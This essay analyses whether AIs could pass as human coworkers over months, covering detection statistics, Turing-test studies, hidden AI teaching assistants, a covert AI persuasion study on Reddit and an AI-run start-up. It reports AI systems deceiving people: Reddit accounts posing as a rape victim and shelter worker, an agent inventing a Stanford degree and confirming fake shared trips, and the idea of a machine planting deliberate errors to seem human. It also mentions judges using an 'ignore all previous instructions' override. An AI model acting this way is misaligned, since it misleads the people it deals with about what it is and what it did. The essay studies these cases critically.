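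Suppose a human makes a typing error in the first message of the day on 55 per cent of days, an AI does so on 45 per cent, and they are otherwise identical. The distance between them is 0.1. The best possible judge, seeing one day's message, calls the writer human if it contains an error and an AI if it doesn't, and is wrong 45 per cent of the time.

One could require the AI to match the whole distribution of human behaviour, so that no judge would have more than a tiny advantage in telling them apart. Mitropolsky and colleagues also define this requirement, which they call statistical imitation. After any conversation so far, the probabilities of the imitator's next message must be nearly the same as those of the human's. They point out that this can't be tested well because there are infinitely many possible conversations. A judge makes testing manageable by choosing a few of them.

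The tradeoff is a weaker conclusion. In cryptography, a pseudorandom number generator must produce output that no judge with realistic computing power can tell apart from truly random numbers, which is why people can safely use it in their place. An AI that has fooled five colleagues has met a much lower standard.

### An exchange as a kind of proof

Two decades earlier, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) had compared the test with interactive proofs from computer science. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, and the chance of being fooled shrinks with every round.

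In Shieber's example, Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines differ in more than the arrangement of their dots, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one, shuffles its dots and asks Peter which one she picked. He can work it out if the networks really differ, but otherwise he can only guess, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. If he is bluffing, his chance of being right in all of ten rounds is less than one in a thousand.

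Shieber offers this as an analogy, and doesn't claim that the Turing test is a proof in the mathematical sense. The point is that a sample of answers can support a conclusion about answers nobody asked for. Suppose that we credit a machine with a general ability to converse only if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If the judge picks 100 at random and the machine handles more than 75 of them well, the chance that it lacks the ability is, on Shieber's bound, about 1 in 500. (Strictly, this is the chance that a machine without the ability would do so well.)

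The analogy also implies that the firm's chat logs are weaker evidence for an outsider than for the colleagues who chose the questions. A transcript of an interactive proof convinces only the questioner, because nobody else can be sure the questions were unpredictable. A judge who asked only about subjects the machine was known to handle well would produce an impressive log.

### How small clues add up

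Suppose the judge sees the AI every working day for 200 days. Each evening she writes "human" or "machine" in a notebook, using only that day's evidence, and at the end she chooses whichever word appears more often, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If each day's guess is right 55 per cent of the time and the days are independent, the expected number of correct entries is 110, with a standard deviation of about 7. Most of her entries would be wrong only if the number of correct ones fell more than about 1.4 standard deviations below 110, so her final verdict is right about 92 per cent of the time. If each guess is right 52 per cent of the time, the expected number is 104 and the verdict is right about 71 per cent of the time.

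| Working days | Final accuracy at 55% a day | Final accuracy at 52% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 20 (about a month) | 67% | 57% |
| 125 (about six months) | 87% | 67% |
| 200 | 92% | 71% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, with days in place of jurors. It applies to majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 71 is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, reaching that accuracy takes 1,771 voters. The advantage over chance is a fifth as large, so the judge needs about 25 times as many votes.

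Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reach a similar square law for the best possible detector of machine-written text. The number of independent samples needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance between human and machine text for a single sample. They conclude that detection is possible for any δ above zero, given enough text. In the firm of ten, a good enough judge would therefore eventually identify an AI with any lasting difference from humans, as long as the judge keeps getting new independent evidence.

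### When the days are not independent

Colleagues have moods, deadlines and habits that last longer than a day. If whatever made an AI look human on Monday lasts until Friday, 200 days give the judge only 40 separate clues, and accuracy drops from 92 per cent to about 74. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues also have a result for dependent samples, which accounts for how many independent groups the samples form.

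Some clues don't provide independent evidence each time they recur. If a person always writes stiffly, a judge who mistakes stiffness for a sign of a machine will grow more confident over time without becoming more accurate. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by people who weren't native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent. There is no single human style for an AI to match, so a judge needs to know what the particular human foils are like.

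More evidence can't make a perfect judge less accurate, because the judge can ignore it, but Schnell notes that it need not reduce the error to zero. An AI may give itself away in its first week by misusing the expenses form and then learn how to fill it in. If it has no other peculiarities, the next six months won't help the judge tell it from a human.

Judges also learn. A judge who realises in August that one colleague never misremembers a name can scroll back to March and check, so a single discovery can help her reinterpret every earlier day. She can also choose each question based on the last answer. Schnell shows that the best adaptive strategy is at least as good as the best fixed list of questions, since the judge could always use that list, and may be much better. Shieber likewise expects adaptive questions to reduce error faster than random ones.

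There is little direct evidence on how much human judges gain from extra time. When Temtsin and colleagues let interrogators play for as long as they liked, longer games were not significantly more accurate, but interrogators who found an obvious giveaway may have stopped early. Mitropolsky and colleagues used a new judge for every conversation, so they did not test what happens as a judge gains experience.

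The AI can also learn a lot about how people write, complain and apologise from six months with five human colleagues. If it learns to correct its differences faster than the judges learn to spot them, the judges' daily advantage shrinks and the table above overstates how well they would do.

### Comparing notes

Five human judges should do better than one, but less so when they share the same evidence. If each had an independent 71 per cent chance of being right about a certain colleague, a majority of the five would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But these judges have all sat through the same calls and read the same reports. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that independence usually fails in such cases, so the majority's accuracy no longer approaches certainty as jurors are added. If the shared evidence is misleading,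 it can mislead all the judges, however many there are.

Talking before the vote has mixed effects. One judge may have noticed that a colleague's invoices are oddly uniform, while another has heard the same colleague answer a question before it was finished. Neither observation proves much, but someone who knows both may be fairly sure. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) finds that discussion usually helps a group for reasons like this, but identifies four kinds of exception. For example, discussion can lead a group to overweight evidence that many members share.

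In the firm of ten, the judges also don't know which of their colleagues are fellow judges, so an AI can join the conversation and cast suspicion on a human. Even when comparing notes makes the judges' lists more accurate, it makes them less useful as statistics, because five people who have agreed on their answers give closer to one verdict than five.

### How hard it is to show that nobody can tell

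A perfect score would be strong evidence that the judge could tell the AIs from the humans. An outsider choosing five names out of ten has one chance in 252 of naming all the AIs by luck. A human member of staff, who leaves out their own name and chooses from nine, has one chance in 126. Lower scores are much weaker evidence, because a staff member who guesses gets at least three right 64 per cent of the time and at least four right one time in six.

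Showing that judges have no worthwhile advantage takes far more data. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which is at most 1/(2√n) after n independent verdicts. Suppose the judges turn out to be right exactly half the time, and we want to be 95 per cent confident that their true accuracy is no higher than 55 per cent. Then 1.645 standard errors must fit within five percentage points, which takes about 270 verdicts. Ruling out anything above 52 per cent takes about 1,700.

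Even 270 verdicts is a little optimistic. If the AI were indistinguishable, the judges would still score above 50 per cent by chance about half the time, and the result would then miss the target. To give such an AI a four-in-five chance of passing, the organisers would need about 620 verdicts.

One office can't supply 270 independent verdicts. Even if each human contributed one, which is a generous assumption when everyone in an office judges the same five AIs, reaching 270 would take 54 offices with a total of 270 humans and 270 AIs, all running for six months. A single firm in which nobody does better than guessing is interesting, but it is weak statistical evidence that people can't tell the AIs from humans.

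Small experiments have the same problem. Temtsin and colleagues also staged Turing's man–woman game, and 16 of the 37 interrogators (43 per cent) identified the players correctly, which did not differ significantly from chance. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 28 to 59 per cent, so the result does not rule out that interrogators do better than chance and are right, say, 58 per cent of the time.

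### The password

A single missing fact can also expose an imitator at once. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of an agent B that asks its partner for a password. Every copy of B has the password in its configuration, but A doesn't. Even if A can do everything else B can, it fails the test completely, and B's advantage reaches the maximum of one half.

They also propose a version in which A may question a specimen of B before the test begins. A asks for the password, B gives it, and A can then imitate B perfectly. A already had the ability and lacked only the password. The questioning has to end before the test begins, because otherwise A could forward every message to a real B and send back the answers. The firm of ten needs a similar rule, or an AI could secretly hire a freelancer to write its messages.

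Humans in an office could accidentally come to share knowledge that exposes the AIs. Suppose the owner posts a welcome card with a heron on the front to each human's home. Months later, somebody asks which bird was on the card, and the AIs don't know. An AI could be an excellent bookkeeper and still fail that question. The organisers can give everyone the same information at the start, but people also share a great deal that no organiser would think to list.

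A longer test gives the judges more time to find such a question and more days over which to add up slight differences in style, so a pass is more impressive. For a judge to be no more than 55 per cent accurate after 125 independent days, her accuracy on a single day can be no more than about 50.6 per cent. An AI that passed against competent judges in enough offices would therefore have to be extremely close to human in everything they looked at. But a failure is less informative in a longer test. An AI that loses a five-minute game has usually done something conspicuous, while one that loses after a year may only have used slightly too few commas, because any lasting difference is enough to fail, whether or not it has anything to do with ability.

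## What experiments on passing as human have found

Most experiments on whether people can tell an AI from a human have lasted minutes rather than months. In one of the most careful, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran Turing's three-player game online with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

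### Five minutes with a person and a machine

Each judge exchanged typed messages with a human and an AI at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human, how confident they were, and why. Participants took turns as the judge and as the human being judged, and the software delayed the AI's messages so that judges couldn't identify it by its speed. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and just over four minutes.

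Some of the models got only a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human, and gave them useful background such as recent news. Others also got a persona prompt, which told them to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying out five prompts and seven models.

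Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. In earlier three-player experiments, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

| How often judges chose the AI as the human | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific users, 5 minutes | Prolific users, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
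| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The two five-minute studies included ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to play a psychotherapist, as a check on the judges. It looks for key words in what a person types and fits them into stock replies, so "I am tired" might come back as "How long have you been tired?" If the judges had simply guessed, every machine would have scored about 50 per cent and seemed to pass. Across the two studies, they chose ELIZA as the human only 23 per cent of the time, so they could evidently tell some machines from people.

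Still, judges picked ELIZA, a program some sixty years old, over a real person nearly a quarter of the time. People have long read human qualities into simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect, and critics of the Turing test argue that it makes humans poor judges. Jones and Bergen found partial support for this, but also another explanation. Many of the judges who picked ELIZA did so because it wasn't polite and helpful like the AIs they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

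Judges would choose an indistinguishable machine as the human half the time, but they chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games. They must have noticed some real difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans it was compared with, and taken it as a sign of humanity. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine 73 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one of any two human players might win more than half the games. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 fools people. It gives less reason to think a machine could pass as human for six months in an office, because a judge who learns that one slangy, introverted colleague is an AI can start to suspect the others.

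### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk about the other players' jobs or what they had done that day in 61 per cent of the games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked questions that tested knowledge and reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent, and asked outright whether the player was human in 19 per cent.

Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's prompt, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, so it isn't clear whether these strategies worked or whether sharper judges happened to use them. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind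 on one's face that they can easily write about them.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. Some could only say that their choice felt right. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a player handled questions, such as always asking one back, or what the player didn't know. Several correctly picked the human because that player had made a mistake or lacked a fact that any AI would have had, so a machine has to hide some of its knowledge to pass as human in this game.

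With one exception, the students were better judges than the Prolific users whichever strategy they used. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they shared a campus with the human foils, so they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, over a fellow student, in 69 per cent of games. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots often didn't consistently help the judges.

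### Three times as long

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, which judges couldn't end early. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. In 396 games with 205 Prolific users, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Players exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before, but the number of messages in a game didn't affect the judge's accuracy.

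The judges identified the human correctly in 67 of 151 games against Llama. If we treat the games as independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the judges' true accuracy was no higher than about 51 per cent, which is at most a slight advantage over guessing. Some judges played more than once, so the games weren't quite independent. The result applies to paid volunteers with no training and no particular reason to care about the answer. Jones and Bergen want to see longer games, expert judges, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback.

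Jones and Bergen interpret the game as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, lack of intelligence was probably the most obvious way to spot a machine, but machines are now so good at chess and arithmetic that judges look for other signs. Even "humanlikeness" has to be interpreted carefully, since GPT-4.5 can't literally be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each player with their own idea of what people and machines are like. As that idea changes, the same machine might do better or worse.

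### Captions, colours and eye movements

For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. The three language tasks were writing a caption for a picture, giving the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour in a picture, listing objects in it, and moving the eyes across it. The researchers then ran 72,191 tests in which one of 1,916 human judges or ten AI judges saw an answer and had to say whether it came from a human or a machine.

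Human judges were only slightly better than chance at telling AI answers from human ones. They identified 67 per cent of human captions correctly but only 46 per cent of AI captions, an average of about 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The average was also about 57 per cent for conversations, and 53 per cent for word associations. Averages for the vision tasks were between 56 and 58 per cent. Telling judges beforehand that half the answers were human didn't significantly change their accuracy. A group of 33 AI experts was better than other people at spotting AI answers, but no better at recognising human ones.

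One of the best imitators was BlenderBot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT. Judges took the speakers for humans 67 per cent of the time when two copies of BlenderBot talked to each other, compared with 64 per cent when two people did.

In these tests the judges only read conversations that had already taken place. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a human and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges, the judges identified the machine every time. GPT-3.5 had an invented personal profile, but it did badly on personal questions, answered chemistry and physics questions too well, and sometimes refused to answer, explaining that it was an AI. The people being questioned typed on phones, so the speed and length of their replies may also have helped the judges. In another version, these people tried to sound like machines, and the judges still made no mistakes.

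Some of this was due to the model's safety training rather than a lack of ability. When the researchers ran another 188 games using Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled, the 28 judges no longer scored perfectly, though they did get better as the conversation went on, up to the limit of eight exchanges. Jones and Bergen, however, found that more messages didn't help. The experiments used different models and prompts, so their results don't show how much an extra ten minutes helps. They do suggest that clues go out of date quickly, since personal questions exposed GPT-3.5 but questions about human experience were nearly useless against the later models with a persona.

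Software often distinguished human from AI output better than people did. A simple classifier, trained on examples without the pictures, correctly identified 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of AI captions. It detected BlenderBot more easily than any other chatbot, although people found BlenderBot the hardest to detect. But the classifier had seen far more labelled examples than any human judge. When the researchers trained it on only as many examples as the judges had received with feedback, people did better than the classifier on captions, worse on word associations and about the same on conversation.

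Zhang and colleagues also compared how well models imitated people with how they scored on the usual measures of quality. For captions, these measure how closely a model's text matches captions people wrote for the same picture. Judges found some models about equally easy to detect even though their quality scores differed. The captioning model GIT scored higher on quality than BLIP, but BLIP passed for human more often. Most of the models in this study are several generations old, so its detection rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

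### Models imitating models

Mitropolsky and colleagues found a closer link between imitation and ability when AI models imitated each other instead of people. They ran their Generalized Turing Test 2,160 times, with each of nine models trying to tell copies of itself from imitators. Each model's score averaged how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked highest, and Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, ranked last. The ranking broadly agreed with three established leaderboards, although the experiment used no fixed questions. Models that were good at fooling judges were not always good at judging. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges 91 per cent of the time, more than any other model, but judged correctly only 55 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 fooled its judges slightly more often than Gemini did, despite ranking well below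 it on the leaderboards.

The results for imitating humans and imitating models may differ because the tasks require different abilities. A model imitating Claude may have to solve a hard problem as Claude would, which a weak model can't do, whereas a model imitating an ordinary person can reply that it is bad at maths. The judges also tested different things. Of the 2,817 conversations in which the researchers found a recognisable test question, 63 per cent included one about science, mathematics, logic, coding or facts, while Jones and Bergen's human judges tested knowledge and reasoning in 12 per cent of games. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with quality scores covered only captions.

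Mitropolsky and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation for five pairs of models. Claude's accuracy at detecting Gemini's imitation of it rose from 40 per cent after one turn to 90 per cent after three or more. Ministral nearly always failed to detect Gemini's imitation, however many turns it had. Extra time helps only judges who can use it, which matters when comparing a Prolific user with a colleague of six months.

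### A semester with hidden teaching assistants

A few AIs have spent weeks or months among people who didn't know which accounts were AIs. Going undetected is evidence that an AI can pass as human only if someone was checking for AIs, because otherwise even a poor imitation could go unnoticed.

In early 2016, Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added a program named Jill Watson to the teaching assistants on an online AI course with about 300 students. Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016) describes how Goel's team built the program on IBM's Watson platform, using some 40,000 old forum posts. It answered routine questions, such as where to find an assignment. At first its answers were often irrelevant, and the team posted them in a forum that students couldn't see. Later, human assistants passed on the answers that the program gave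 with at least 97 per cent confidence. The program began posting directly to students at the end of March.

On 26 April, Goel told the students that Jill was a computer program. One student had wondered publicly in February whether Jill was a computer. Going unnoticed was still a modest achievement, because nobody had asked the class to look for a program, and Jill had been posting unaided for only about a month, on questions with short, standard answers.

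The next autumn's class is much more informative, because Goel told the students at the start that some of their teaching assistants might be computers. Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson, Round Three* (2017) reports that the course had 400 students and 15 teaching assistants, two of them AIs. All but the head assistant used false names, and Goel watched for months as students tried to work out which were computers. One AI, "Stacy Sisko", replied to students' introductions and wrote weekly updates. The other, "Ian Braun", answered routine questions, but only when it had 97 per cent confidence in an answer.

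At the end of the semester, slightly more than half the students correctly named Stacy as a computer, but only 16 per cent named Ian. More than 10 per cent wrongly named two of the human assistants. If students generally mistake humans for computers 10 per cent of the time, which is probably too high an estimate, they suspected Ian hardly more than they would a person. On that assumption, students with an even chance of meeting a human or an AI would have been right about 70 per cent of the time when the AI was Stacy and 53 per cent when it was Ian.

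Ian probably succeeded largely because it did so little. A person and a program sound much alike when they tell students the maximum length of an essay. Stacy commented on students' home towns and employers, which gave the students far more evidence of whether it was human. A colleague in the firm of ten couldn't do the job while saying as little as Ian did.

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, interviewed a student who had made a game of the guessing. The student noticed that one assistant had answered a question correctly but quoted material from an earlier semester that was not in the current course. Spotting this kind of clue takes a good knowledge of the shared material rather than skill at judging prose, and long-standing colleagues have plenty of that knowledge.

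### Four months on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, an anonymous team from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments on 1,061 posts. For each post, the software wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best one, and an account posted it after a delay, usually around 15 minutes. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports a total of more than 1,700 comments. In some, the accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter or a Black man.

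The AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, the forum's users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post that the moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Users might therefore reasonably have assumed they were dealing with people, and nobody had asked them to look for machines. The team also deliberately concealed the experiment. Its members checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared, so a human reader was involved throughout. Although the accounts were active for four months, any one user might have seen only a single comment or a short exchange, which is a much easier test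 than dealing with the same five people for four months.

The silence is also weak evidence about what readers thought, since some may have had suspicions and said nothing. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for having no controls for bots, so some of the users who noticed nothing may not have been people. Reddit's automatic spam filters may have caught more of the accounts than readers did. According to a report on the website Administrata, the filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else. However, spam filters can react to how an account behaves as well as to what it writes.

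### A company that didn't hide its AIs

The journalist Evan Ratliff created a setting closer to the firm of ten. In June 2025 he began building HurumoAI, a start-up with five AI agents as its co-founders and staff. The agents could send email, chat on Slack, make phone calls and appear on video. That autumn they took on a human intern, Julia, initially for a month.

In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff explains that everyone who applied for the internship knew the staff were AIs, so the start-up didn't test whether agents could hide that they were AIs. Ratliff says Julia could tell at once when she spoke to them, because "they give themselves away very quickly". But the company's troubles suggest what a colleague might notice over weeks that a judge would miss in 15 minutes.

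*Welcome Aboard* (2026), an episode of Ratliff's podcast Shell Game, follows the internship. When Julia joined Slack, the agents all welcomed her within seconds of one another, in almost the same words. Julia and her supervisor, an agent named Megan, discussed social media plans for about 15 minutes on their first call before Megan hung up. Julia called back immediately, and Megan asked whether she'd had any ideas about social media yet. Megan later ended the internship by voicemail. Two weeks after that, Megan messaged her about the next day's meeting and denied having fired her.

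Most of these failures came from how the agents stored their memories. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff describes a running document of everything each agent had done. The document took time to update, and the agent apparently drew on only parts of it in any one conversation. The document sometimes helped an agent seem human. When Ratliff asked Kyle, the agent acting as chief executive, about its past, it made up a degree from Stanford and jobs at two start-ups. These details went into its document, so it repeated them in later conversations.

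A suspicious colleague could easily use the same arrangement to expose an agent. Ratliff found that if a stranger reminded Kyle of a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would agree and add details about where they had eaten. Most people would say they had never met the stranger. A better memory system might fix this, and Ratliff says an organised database would have been better than one long document. The failures therefore count against his agents more than against AI in general.

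LinkedIn bans automated accounts and, unlike Julia, was looking for them. It soon removed all the agents' profiles except Kyle's. Kyle gathered more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew it was an AI. LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Kyle to speak by video to more than 500 employees, and the company banned Kyle's account the next day.

### The missing workplace trial

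None of these experiments had humans and AIs share a full range of work in the same workplace for weeks while the humans tried to identify the AIs. Students in Goel's autumn class had weeks to look and had been warned about the AIs, but the AIs did only a small part of a teaching assistant's job. The Zurich team's AI accounts discussed almost any topic, but with people who had no reason to suspect them. At HurumoAI, the agents shared an office's daily work with a human who knew from the start that they were AIs.

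So these experiments don't support the inference that if people can't pick out GPT-5 in 15 minutes, colleagues couldn't pick it out in six months. Small clues could also add up over that time. The results of the 15-minute games against Llama are consistent with judges being right 51 per cent of the time. A colleague with that accuracy who spent two hours a day with the AI for six months would have about 1,000 quarter-hours to judge. If each gave independent evidence, the majority verdict would be right about 74 per cent of the time. Real clues overlap, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, but a colleague can also do things a 15-minute judge can't, such as mention in August a March trip that never happened.

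## Being capable and passing as human

Doing a job well and passing as human are different abilities, and a machine can have one without the other. If someone ran the missing workplace trial and the human staff correctly identified all five AIs, the vote would not show whether the AIs were bad at the work or so good at it that nobody could mistake them for people.

| | Colleagues take it for a human | Colleagues can tell it is an AI |
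|---|---|---|
| Does the job well | A bookkeeping AI that keeps accurate books, answers at a human pace and has a believable life story | A bookkeeping AI that closes the month's accounts in four seconds and says truthfully that it is an AI |
| Does the job badly | A chatbot that makes typing errors, avoids hard questions and blames its mistakes on being new | A chatbot that invents invoices and sends every customer the same apology |

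If every machine belonged in the top left or bottom right of this table, a vote on who is human would also show who can do the job. *Beyond the Turing Test* criticizes the imitation game for requiring a computer to act human as well as intelligent, which obscures how intelligent it is.

### Abilities that give a machine away

A capable AI might reveal that it is not human by answering messages at four in the morning, commenting on a 40-page contract within six seconds, or knowing as much about Portuguese tax as about repairing databases. It may also say that it is an AI if a colleague asks. These signs come from having more speed, breadth and stamina than people do, and from honesty that most employers would want from their staff.

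Too much skill can make a human look like a machine. Hayes and Ford recount in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that some judges in a Loebner Prize contest decided a woman was a program because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs full of information.

Turing recognized that a machine might be able to think and still fail to pass as human. If a man tried to pass for a machine, he wrote, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Nobody would conclude from this that the man couldn't think.

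A judge could also use arithmetic to identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing answered that the machine would make mistakes on purpose, and would have to choose them carefully because the wrong sort would look like a mechanical fault. The wrong sum in the paper's specimen answers is a suitable mistake, whether or not Turing intended it. It is exactly 100 too small, as if a person had forgotten to carry the one into the hundreds column.

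A wrong sum is harmless in a party game, but in an office it can mean that a supplier receives £100 too little. An AI that planted errors in the ledger to pass as human would be doing its job worse. It could make errors only in conversation, such as misremembering a football score, but then a colleague might notice that its ledger is never wrong.

### Con artists and aeroplanes

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, both AI researchers, thought the Turing test was harming their field. Their main objection was that a machine trying to win must think about the impression it is making, hide any inhuman talents and be ready to answer accusations, because it has to persuade the judge that the real human is the machine. They wrote that developers who aimed at this would produce "an artificial con artist".

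They also criticised the game's experimental design, because it counts as a success when the judge finds no difference between a machine and a person. Psychology students learn early to avoid such designs, since there may be no difference or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. The critics also argued that the game can't measure partial progress, because a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would nearly always lose Turing's original party game. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also objects that the test is all or nothing.

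Organisers can partly answer this criticism by comparing how often judges mistake successive models for a person. But this measures only progress in passing as human. If the rate for a bookkeeping AI rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the AI may have become better at bookkeeping, or it may only have become better at small talk.

Hayes and Ford expected a truly human-like program to be nearly useless, because the world already has plenty of humans. The interest in drop-in remote workers suggests they were wrong about demand. Many firms would pay for a machine that could take over a person's work without the firm having to reorganize, but few would pay extra for it to pretend to be human, for example by inventing a childhood.

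Hayes and Ford compare the Turing test to judging aircraft by their resemblance to birds, a test an airliner would fail even though it flies. Early inventors put beaks on their flying machines, and a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still proposed flapping wings. Engineers made faster progress once they stopped copying birds and set themselves functional goals. The Wright brothers worked separately on lift, power-to-weight ratio, and controlling the aircraft's movements, using unbirdlike equipment such as box kites and launch catapults.

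The comparison shows that failing to imitate something doesn't prove a lack of ability, but it applies less well to AGI, which requires breadth. As Hayes and Ford point out, aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound but will probably never land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. If "general flight" meant everything birds can do in the air, an airliner wouldn't have it, and a judge would be right to fail it for being unable to land on a branch. So when colleagues identify a coworker as an AI, it matters whether they noticed something it couldn't do or only something it did differently.

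### French's argument from human associations

The psychologist Robert French reaches a stronger conclusion through a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagines an island where the only flying animals anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they devise a Seagull Test. They track a gull and a machine on two radar screens, and if they can ever tell which is which, they won't certify that the machine can fly. Jets and helicopters fail this test, and so would bats and hummingbirds. Perhaps only gulls from that island would pass.

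French thinks the imitation game has the same fault, and that no computer could get round it by disguising its speed or style. The argument runs as follows:

1. Over a lifetime, people build up a vast network of associations, mostly unconscious, and people from the same culture share much of it.
2. Typed questions can reveal this network.
3. Nobody can write all these associations into a machine or derive them from a theory, so a machine would have to experience the world as humans do to acquire them.
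4. No computer has had such experience, or will in the foreseeable future.
5. Judges can't exclude the revealing questions, because questions that test intelligence, such as those about categories and analogies, depend on the same associations.

If all this is true, a well-prepared judge can identify any computer, however intelligent it is.

French gives several examples of revealing questions. People recognise "butter" as a word faster when they have just seen "bread" than when they have just seen "dog", so a judge could time the candidates on a list of such pairs. A judge could also ask them to rate invented names. "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear, perhaps because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", but it would be a terrible name for a glamorous film star. Or the judge could ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places. Most people think of children hiding in piles of leaves, though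 no definition of dry leaves mentions this. In each case the judge tries the questions on other people beforehand and picks as the human the candidate whose answers are closer to their average.

The answers may even depend on a candidate's body. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would be very different for it, so it would form different associations, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, repeats that a judge can use typed questions to detect physical differences between candidates without seeing them.

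### Can a machine learn the associations from text?

The most contested step is the claim that a machine needs human experience to acquire human associations. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) tried to extract these associations from text instead, using AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for an actress, an accountant and a bear, Turney counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near each of those three words on pages about the right subject. The search matched 1 of 12,216 pages for the actress, 4 of 21,682 for the accountant and 421 of 508,833 for the bear. These results gave scores of 1, 2 and 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, the order French had expected.

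The actress's score depends on a single page, however, and "Fluffy" probably accounts for much of the bear's. Turney also worked out the queries by hand, though he didn't change them after seeing the results. Counting neighbouring words ignores how they are related, so a good judge could probably have found questions that defeated the method. Still, the results show that people leave traces of their associations in what they write, and that a machine without a body can find some of them.

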